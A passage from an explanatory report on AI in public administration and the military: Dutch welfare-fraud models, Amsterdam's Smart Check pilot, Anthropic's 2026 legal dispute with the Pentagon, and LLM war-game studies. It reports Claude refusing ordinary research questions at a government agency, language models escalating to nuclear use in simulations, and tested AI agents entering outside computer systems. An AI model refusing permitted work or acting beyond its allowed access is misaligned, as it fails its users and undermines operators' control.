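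Rule 11 covers the papers that parties and their lawyers submit, not the drafts that a judge's staff write. The main safeguards for those drafts are the judge's review and the right to appeal. An appeal works only if a party notices the error and can afford to pursue it. That is least likely for self-represented parties, who make up most of the US entries in Charlotin's database.

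## Welfare fraud detection in the Netherlands

Governments also use risk scores to decide whose benefit claims to check. Two linked Dutch cases are unusually well documented. The national tax authority used a model that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign, and the wider scandal over the authority's treatment of parents brought down the government in 2021. Amsterdam then tried to build a fair model, tested it on real applicants and abandoned it.

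### The tax authority's risk model

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. The tax authority pays it in advance, usually before anyone has checked the claim, and reclaims the money later if something was wrong. This reliance on trust makes the system easy to abuse. From 2011 politicians wanted more done about fraud, and the pressure grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. This background comes from *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) into how the tax authority used applicants' nationality.

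The tax authority started using a "risk classification model" in 2013. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision that later fined the finance minister, a self-learning algorithm used dozens of indicators, such as the number of children, to estimate whether an application contained a mistake. Self-learning means the algorithm could adjust itself from experience, without a programmer writing each change. It sent the riskiest applications to staff, who reviewed them by hand. The model could not refuse or reclaim a benefit itself.

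One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. People with only foreign nationalities counted as non-Dutch, which, combined with other indicators, raised their chance of a manual review. The tax authority had added this indicator because of what its earlier checks had found. Those findings are weak support, since an office that checks foreigners more often will also find more of their mistakes.

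Nationality is partly relevant to the benefit, because a foreigner must live in the country lawfully to receive it. But Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the tax authority could have used less intrusive data, and judged the nationality indicator discriminatory because it treated people differently without an objective justification. The tax authority used the indicator from at least March 2016 until October 2018.

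### The model, the law and the officials

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud over six years in the childcare benefit scandal, most of them migrants or children of migrants. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes harm to tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, mostly on low incomes, and attributes it to racial profiling in the model's design. Neither total separates parents selected by the model from those investigators found in other ways.

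The model influenced who was checked, but how much a checked parent could have to repay depended on the law, which the tax authority applied as all or nothing. For example, a year of childcare might cost €11,000, with the benefit covering €10,000 and the parents owing €1,000. If the parents had proof of paying only €700 of their share, the tax authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

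Officials made matters worse. The National Ombudsman found in 2017 that the benefits office had been disproportionately harsh, and a government advisory committee later concluded that it had deliberately sought out and crossed the limits of enforcement. Officials also discriminated independently of the model. When they investigated organised fraud, they routinely looked up the nationalities of the applicants involved, including second nationalities, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens judged this discriminatory too.

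Under these rules, selecting applications for review at random would still have ruined families, though it would not have picked foreigners more often. If the rules had been proportionate and the officials patient, a wrongly flagged parent might have spent only an afternoon looking for receipts. The model therefore mainly made the harm fall more heavily on foreigners, while the law and the officials made it severe. A better algorithm alone would not have prevented the scandal, although Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) mentions algorithms in its subtitle.

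The case clearly supports the claim that institutions already use AI in economic administration, but it is weaker evidence that a system can pass its tests and still harm society. The minister admitted that nobody had properly justified the nationality indicator, and a serious test would probably have caught the problem.

### Fines, compensation and supervision

The case also bears on the claim that research must start before the use of AI becomes hard to reverse. The data protection authority received a tip about nationality in April 2017. That July, the tax authority told the regulator that it held no data on second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not select people for checks by nationality. In April 2019, the director of the benefits office conceded that the first statement was wrong and the second incomplete. The indicator had been removed six months earlier, but the tax authority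 did not finish deleting the stored second nationalities until June 2020.

In late 2020 the government promised €30,000 to each wronged parent, and more to those who could show larger losses. It resigned in January 2021. Assessing the larger losses one by one has taken years. According to Collingridge's dilemma, controlling a technology late is slow and costly. Here the software was easier to correct than the debts and the damage to parents' lives.

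In November 2021 Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million for storing second nationalities and for using nationality in the model and in fraud investigations. Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a law firm's timeline of privacy fines, also lists a €3.7 million fine in April 2022 over FSV, a separate fraud blacklist that the tax authority had kept for years without a legal basis, with incorrect data and poor security. Both fines moved money within the state, so they probably mattered more as public findings than as punishment.

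In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens urgently asked the tax authority to plan a check of its automated selection tools, partly against the European limits on decisions made without human involvement. Its March 2026 letter, *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst*, still refers to intensified supervision of the tax authority.

### What Amsterdam set out to build

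Amsterdam started designing a system called Smart Check in 2019, which its officials wanted to avoid the mistakes behind the earlier scandals. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published a joint investigation of the project in June 2025. Their statistical work appears in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

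When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and payment may be delayed while they do. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city and a former fraud investigator, told reporters that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

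Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those it did investigate, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people in debt collection.

The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how it reached a score. In its basic form the model learns a separate function for each characteristic and adds up the results:

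*total = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)*

Here *x*₁ might be the applicant's assets and *f*₁(*x*₁) the points they add or subtract. The model converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, and Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56. A caseworker could see, for instance, that most of a high score came from the number of addresses on file.

The 15 characteristics also included income, housing and earlier benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age. They also tried to avoid proxies, which look neutral but reveal a sensitive characteristic, as a postcode can reveal ethnicity. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the public register of algorithms, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

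### Testing for bias

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff investigated the flagged ones again, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
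| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the last. As with COMPAS, somebody had to choose which measure to prioritize, and the city chose the "false positive share" (the second row) because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

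That choice was defensible but had a weakness. One group of 100 applicants might have 15 people who need no investigation, and another might have 85. If the model wrongly flags 15 people in each group, the city's measure is equal. But in the first group, everyone who needs no investigation faces one, compared with about 18% in the second.

Nationality was not one of the model's inputs, but by the city's measure, the model was still about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as those of Western nationality. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

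The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which agencies rarely do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to send Dutch applicants and women to a needless investigation.

### Reweighting the training data

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not. It gave less weight to the other two groups.

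Suppose the past cases consist of 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and that investigators found problems with 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western ones. The standard version of the technique chooses weights that make both groups look average, with problems in 50 cases out of 100:

| | Problem found | No problem found |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 |
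| Non-Western | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer helps predict whether there was a problem. Using a stand-in for nationality, such as the number of addresses, therefore improves the model's predictions much less.

After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share in the city's tests, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The first model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and Lighthouse Reports found that this gap grew after the correction. The city had not checked for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model can treat migrants fairly on average and still treat migrant women unfairly.

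### The pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications, with consequences for the people it flagged. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the city's register lists April to July.

The model did not meet the city's aims. It mostly increased the number of investigations instead of reducing it, and its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

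The 22% figure needs some caution because the published comparison gives no margin of error. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 40 of the men, a 22% higher rate would mean about 49 women, and a difference of nine people could easily be chance. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, chance would be a much less likely explanation. The analysis also depended on the city because privacy law barred it from handing over individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the reporters sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals. The officials could not exactly reproduce all of their own earlier results, but the differences did not change the overall picture.

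Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model. But Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, admitted that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The projected savings, if real, would have covered that in less than three months, so the experiment was reasonable to try.

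### Why the correction failed on new applicants

The results from past data would carry over only if new applications resembled the old ones. This was the environmental assumption (φ), and it was false.

The training data came from investigations, mostly of people whom caseworkers already suspected. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas in ordinary practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

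A hypothetical model shows why this matters. It flags 70% of the applications that need investigation and 30% of those that do not. If half of 1,000 applications need investigation, it flags 350 correctly and 150 wrongly, so 70% of its flags are right. If only 7% need it, it flags 49 correctly and 279 wrongly, so about 15% are right. The real pilot did much better than that, but Lighthouse Reports thinks that the threshold was too low for the real population and that the city could easily have raised it.

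The reversed bias is harder to explain. One plausible explanation is that reweighting applies a fixed correction based on the differences between groups in the old cases. If the link between nationality and errors was weaker among the 2023 applicants than in the old investigations, that correction would have been too strong and could have reversed the bias. Lighthouse Reports does not settle the cause, and chance may account for part of it.

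The labels were also uncertain. The city admitted that staff had to use their own judgement about what was worth investigating. A flag therefore counted as wrong when an employee considered it wrong, and the employees had their own biases.

Smart Check is good evidence that a system can pass careful tests and still do harm in use. Nobody involved was careless in the way the tax authority had been. The failure came from a difference between the training data and the real population, which people who build models know how to look for. This supports the claim that safety researchers should do part of this work.

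### Two lessons from Smart Check

Amsterdam's testing worked. The city looked for bias before it could harm anyone, limited the first live use to a few months and stopped when the results were bad. The tax authority, by contrast, kept its nationality indicator for at least two and a half years. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often. It suspended the model only after journalists had found bias against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. Amsterdam's tests also showed that the caseworkers were biased, which would have been useful to know even without a model.

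The city has made little use of that knowledge so far. It went back to relying on caseworkers and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to a biased process is also a decision. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. One possible reason is that a single model applies the same mistake to every application in the city, while caseworkers' mistakes vary more. This would favor caseworkers only if their biases differ, and the city's figures suggest a shared pattern.

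City staff first presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council's comments led the city to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It also called the algorithm disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

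The 3% figure does not fully answer the city's argument, because Smart Check looked for incorrect applications, including honest mistakes that could later leave people in debt. But the council mainly objected to the city scoring people for suspicion at all, whatever the error rate, and even a perfectly unbiased model would have done that. De Zwart similarly asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

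The city could reply that it has to check applications somehow, and that until 2007 it visited every applicant at home. Anyone who objects to suspicion as such has to object to the caseworkers too, as Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, does. She told the reporters that the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory.

De Koning thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. He may have been right that the council would never have supported it, but emotion is a poor reason to dismiss an objection about rights. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* credits the council with "valuable input" on the model but omits that it wanted the project stopped. The same guidelines advise officials to explain their choices honestly.

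The two lessons are compatible. Careful testing can show whether a model does its job, as Amsterdam's did. Whether the city should want that job done is a political question. The city council might have debated it, but learned of the pilot only in the month officials had planned to start it. The AI researcher Hilde Weerts makes a related point in *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the Dutch university magazine Cursor. She argues that people can really establish discrimination only after it has happened, and that preventing it requires addressing its deeper causes. She finds it hard to say whether governments should stop using algorithms to detect fraud.

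### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation has applied to both kinds of system since May 2018. It requires an agency to have a legal basis for using personal data and to use the data fairly, and it limits important decisions about people made by machine alone. That limit was easier to meet in Amsterdam because employees made the final decisions.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to judge whether people are entitled to essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. A new Smart Check would probably count as high-risk, although a tool that only picks applications for investigation is arguably a step removed from those decisions. The Act exempts some preparatory tools, but not those that profile people, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had classed the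 tax authority's model as profiling.

The developers of a welfare fraud detection system would have to manage risks throughout its life, keep records, allow for human oversight and train it on data that represent the people it will score. The data requirement is meant to prevent the kind of mismatch between training data and the people scored that caused problems in Amsterdam. A public body would also have to register the system and assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it.

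These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like these and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Amsterdam had already done much of this voluntarily, including a human rights assessment and an entry in the Dutch register. That entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists fairer treatment and better accuracy than staff among its advantages, although the pilot did not show either. The Act would not have settled the Participation Council's objection either, because it bans some uses of AI but not screening welfare applications for errors.

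## Language models in the US military

Amsterdam published the characteristics its model used and ran reporters' tests on it. Armies rarely allow such scrutiny, and much of what the public knows about language models in the US military comes from a lawsuit. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's language model, Claude, and their court papers disclosed much that would normally have stayed private.

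### From drone footage to text

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Software trained on labelled images marked likely vehicles and people in the footage for an analyst to check. Google supplied some of the technology but decided not to renew its contract after thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, while other companies continued the work. In 2024 an official at US Central Command told reporters that Maven's algorithms had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February, and that people had checked the results.

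Testing software that identifies objects in images is fairly simple. If it finds 90 of 100 trucks and marks ten other objects as trucks, testers can report both kinds of error. They have no similar set of correct answers for checking a language model's summary of a thousand intercepted messages or its draft plan for moving troops. A language model can also do many tasks that nobody tested it on, which is why the rules on its use became so important.

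### What the military does with Claude

The most reliable account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out facts that neither side disputed. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

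Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly in February 2026 that the US military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Three appeals judges wrote that the Department of War had used Claude "in connection with various military operations", in an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

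Accounts of specific operations are less certain, because they come from the press and rest largely on unnamed sources. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian article, relays an Al Jazeera report that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that Claude supported US operations in the Iran war. Neither account describes what the model did. "Support" could mean translating a message or suggesting a target, which carry very different risks.

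There is therefore good evidence that institutions already use AI in security, but much less public evidence about whether this use has made military decisions better or worse.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into its work. Anthropic's terms had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a person deciding on each attack.

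Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms. According to the district court, the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, the company would probably have learned of it only from an insider or a newspaper.

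That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

Anthropic banned the use of Claude for autonomous warfare because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, and a mistake could kill people. It defended its ban on surveillance by arguing that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

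Suppose a surveillance system screens 300 million people for 3,000 who are planning an attack. It finds all 3,000 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That is about 300,000 innocent people, so only about 1% of its flags are right. A more reliable model would flag fewer innocent people. But even a model that never made a mistake would have to examine the private lives of 300 million people, and a government could use the same system to find its critics.

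The ban on autonomous weapons is thus mainly about the risk that a system will fail. Only the ban on surveillance, which is largely about the harm a system could do by working as intended, bears directly on the claim that a system can meet its specification and still harm society. It supports that claim by reasoning rather than by a documented case, since nobody has shown that the Pentagon used Claude for mass surveillance.

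### From the ultimatum to the blacklisting

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. By then, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, were exchanging draft contract language by email. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

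Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats conflict, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

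Amodei replied publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to its demand.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and similar users. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* reproduces Lin's observation that, taken literally, this meant a company that used a Claude chatbot for customer service could not be a defence contractor.

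The formal designation followed on 3 March. In his supporting memo, dated 2 March, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also objected that the company had demanded an approval role in operations, questioned the use of Claude during active operations and become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He later said "approval role" referred to a December meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them for an exception to either ban. On 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

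### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company challenged him in two courts. Lin struck down one designation on 27 August. The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
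| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| What prompted the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld |

The courts could reach opposite results because the laws define the risk differently, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

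The courts disagree about the government's motive. Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and that this violated its right to free speech. She relied partly on Michael's memo, where he gave the company's behaviour in the press as a reason to distrust it. The appeals court found no such retaliation. Both courts may be partly right, since the refusal started the dispute and the publicity may have made the punishment harsher. In November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was a risk because its terms forbid things the military needs. This fits the appeals court's view, but he already knew that this explanation had succeeded in court.

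The courts also differed on how a developer can influence a model. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, but the appeals court thought it was enough that a developer shapes a model's behaviour during training. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

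That worry has a technical basis, because developers do train models to refuse some requests. One of the court's examples was Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at a government agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to Lin's order, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic helped fix the problem, so the incident is weak evidence about the military version. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also test each new Claude model before the military uses it. These tests should catch frequent refusals, though they could miss one that occurs only in an unusual battlefield situation.

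The government conceded that Claude is technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's case against Anthropic in particular therefore depends on whether the company would deliberately train unwanted limits into a model. Lin found no evidence that it would, and the appeals court did not require such evidence.

### How things stand in December 2026

The surviving designation binds contractors. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to treat it as an active requirement, although the California injunction still blocks the broader measures. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.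 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. No news of a decision had appeared by early December.

Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain. But Anthropic gave government agencies access to Mythos, a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. According to press reports in April, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it.

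This is mixed evidence for the claim that AI use becomes hard to reverse. The Pentagon expected to need six months to remove Claude, and trade associations told the district court that some of their members would have to re-engineer products that contained it. Removing the model therefore looked inconvenient but feasible. But the Pentagon was replacing Claude with other language models, and nobody has tested how long it would take to go back to working without any.

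### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said its contract also ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to independently direct autonomous weapons. The weapons clause it published applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so it might protect less if the Pentagon changed its policy. OpenAI also relied on technical safeguards and on running the models in the cloud, where its staff could monitor them.

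Amodei dismissed OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, and later apologised for its tone. As the head of a competitor, he had an obvious interest in criticising OpenAI, and outsiders cannot test either company's safeguards on a classified network. Elon Musk's company xAI had also accepted the "all lawful use" standard, according to press reports.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google disagreed with this approach and filed a brief for Anthropic in a personal capacity. Former service secretaries and 149 former judges also filed in support of Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists a brief for the government from a fellow of the America First Policy Institute.

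As with Google and Maven, one company's refusal changed who supplied the technology. It could not stop the military from using it.

### War games played by language models

Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons is about reliability, which researchers can test. But the best-known experiments study how models lead a country through a crisis, which is a different task.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a language model play the leaders of eight invented countries. On each of 14 turns, the players chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three scenarios: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral start.

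The researchers scored each action for severity, with 60 points for a nuclear action, 28 for a violent but non-nuclear one, 4 for a show of force and minus 2 for a conciliatory step. The scores depend on these weights, which the researchers chose and which count one nuclear strike as much as 15 shows of force. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even when the scenario started out neutral. The models tended to build up arms, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The version of GPT-4 without safety training was the most erratic, which suggests that the training helps.

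These models are now several generations old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a similar experiment with newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which could differ from the signal.

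At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, but full-scale nuclear attacks on cities were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way, however badly it was losing. The models bluffed and reasoned about what their opponents believed, but better reasoning evidently did not make them more cautious.

Both studies are weak evidence about real command. A model may respond as if the exercise were a game, since losing has no consequences for it, or copy the novels and war histories in its training data, where crises usually get worse. Neither study had human players under the same rules, so neither shows whether people would have done better. Results also depend on the set-up. Payne found GPT-5.2 fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a known deadline.

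Above all, the models in these games made every decision, whereas a real headquarters has many people who can question a recommendation. The more realistic danger is that an officer who is short of time will trust a model's summary too much, which neither study measured. The games do show that a model that behaves well in ordinary conversation may not be cautious when given a nuclear arsenal in a simulation. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents being tested had entered outside organisations' computer systems, which is more direct evidence that models can act outside the limits their operators intended.

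### Who should decide

The Pentagon has a good argument, regardless of the insults in Hegseth's posts. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither can replace the head of Anthropic. Commanders also need to know what their equipment will do, and they cannot ask a company for an exception during an attack.

However, refusing to sell something is different from controlling its use. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, and choosing another would have met its need without punishing Anthropic. The strength of this argument depends on the number of suppliers. When several good models are available, one company's refusal does little harm to the military. If only one company had a model good enough for a vital task, or if all of them imposed the same terms, private firms would in effect be making military policy.

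Anthropic's best argument is that it knows its own models well. Amodei told Michael that his proposals came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and he did not question the Pentagon's expertise in its own operations. An aircraft maker similarly states the maximum load for a plane it sells to the air force. The same reasoning supports having safety researchers do part of the work on AI's social effects, since they know best where a model fails.

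The argument applies only to uses for which the model is unreliable. It would no longer apply to targeting if a later Claude became good enough to choose targets, and much of the case against surveillance never depended on reliability. Anthropic also said that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A company may act on its values, but expertise in language models does not give it special authority on how much a state should know about its citizens.

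A third view is that Congress should write the rules for military AI, rather than the Pentagon or a company. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, has argued for this. An "any lawful use" standard protects people only as well as the law does. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban such weapons, and the department can rewrite it. A statute could cover every supplier and would remain in force when the Pentagon changed suppliers, whereas a contract binds only the parties that sign it.

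Congress legislates slowly, and secrecy would make it hard to check whether the military obeyed a law. The law would also be hard to word. If it simply required a person to approve every strike, an officer could comply by approving a hundred of a model's suggestions in an hour, or one every 36 seconds. Legislators would have to decide how much time and information an officer needs to make a real decision, which would require experiments on how well officers catch a model's mistakes under pressure.

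## Entry-level jobs and the pace of adoption

A few officials decided that the Pentagon should use Claude, but in most of the economy, AI spreads one employer at a time. If AI's reach widens with its capability, employers should use it more as models improve, and the effects should start to appear in jobs and pay. Forecasting those effects was the first item on the 2015 agenda. Economists have since collected a lot of data on jobs and pay, but they disagree about how much of what they see is due to AI.

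### Capability against use

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. Models usually succeed at tasks that take a person a minute and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

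*P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)*

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for a task, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so the horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true value could be much higher. An increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in three years.

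Firms' use of AI has grown much more slowly than its capabilities. When the US Census Bureau first asked firms whether they use AI, in September 2023, 3.7% said yes, as Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* reports. Part of the rise since then is due to the bureau later broadening its question. On the broader question, the share rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). That is an increase of about a fifth in eight months. AI's time horizon quadruples in the same period if it doubles every four months, as several recent estimates suggest. If the share of firms using AI kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach half of US firms by early 2031.

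This comparison is rough because a share of firms cannot exceed 100%, and it counts a firm once whether one employee asks a chatbot for a slogan or AI writes most of the firm's software. AI use within firms may be growing faster than the number of firms using it, since TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* reports that median monthly AI spending per employee has doubled since the end of 2025.

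Reliability probably explains part of the gap between capability and use. Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and *β* is 1. By the formula, it succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, 95% of the time on tasks of about 50 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. An employer that can tolerate at most one failure in a hundred could then use it only for tasks of up to about ten minutes, unless somebody checks the longer work. METR's tasks are also self-contained and easy to score, whereas much office work depends on what a colleague meant or what a customer will accept.

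### More code than finished software

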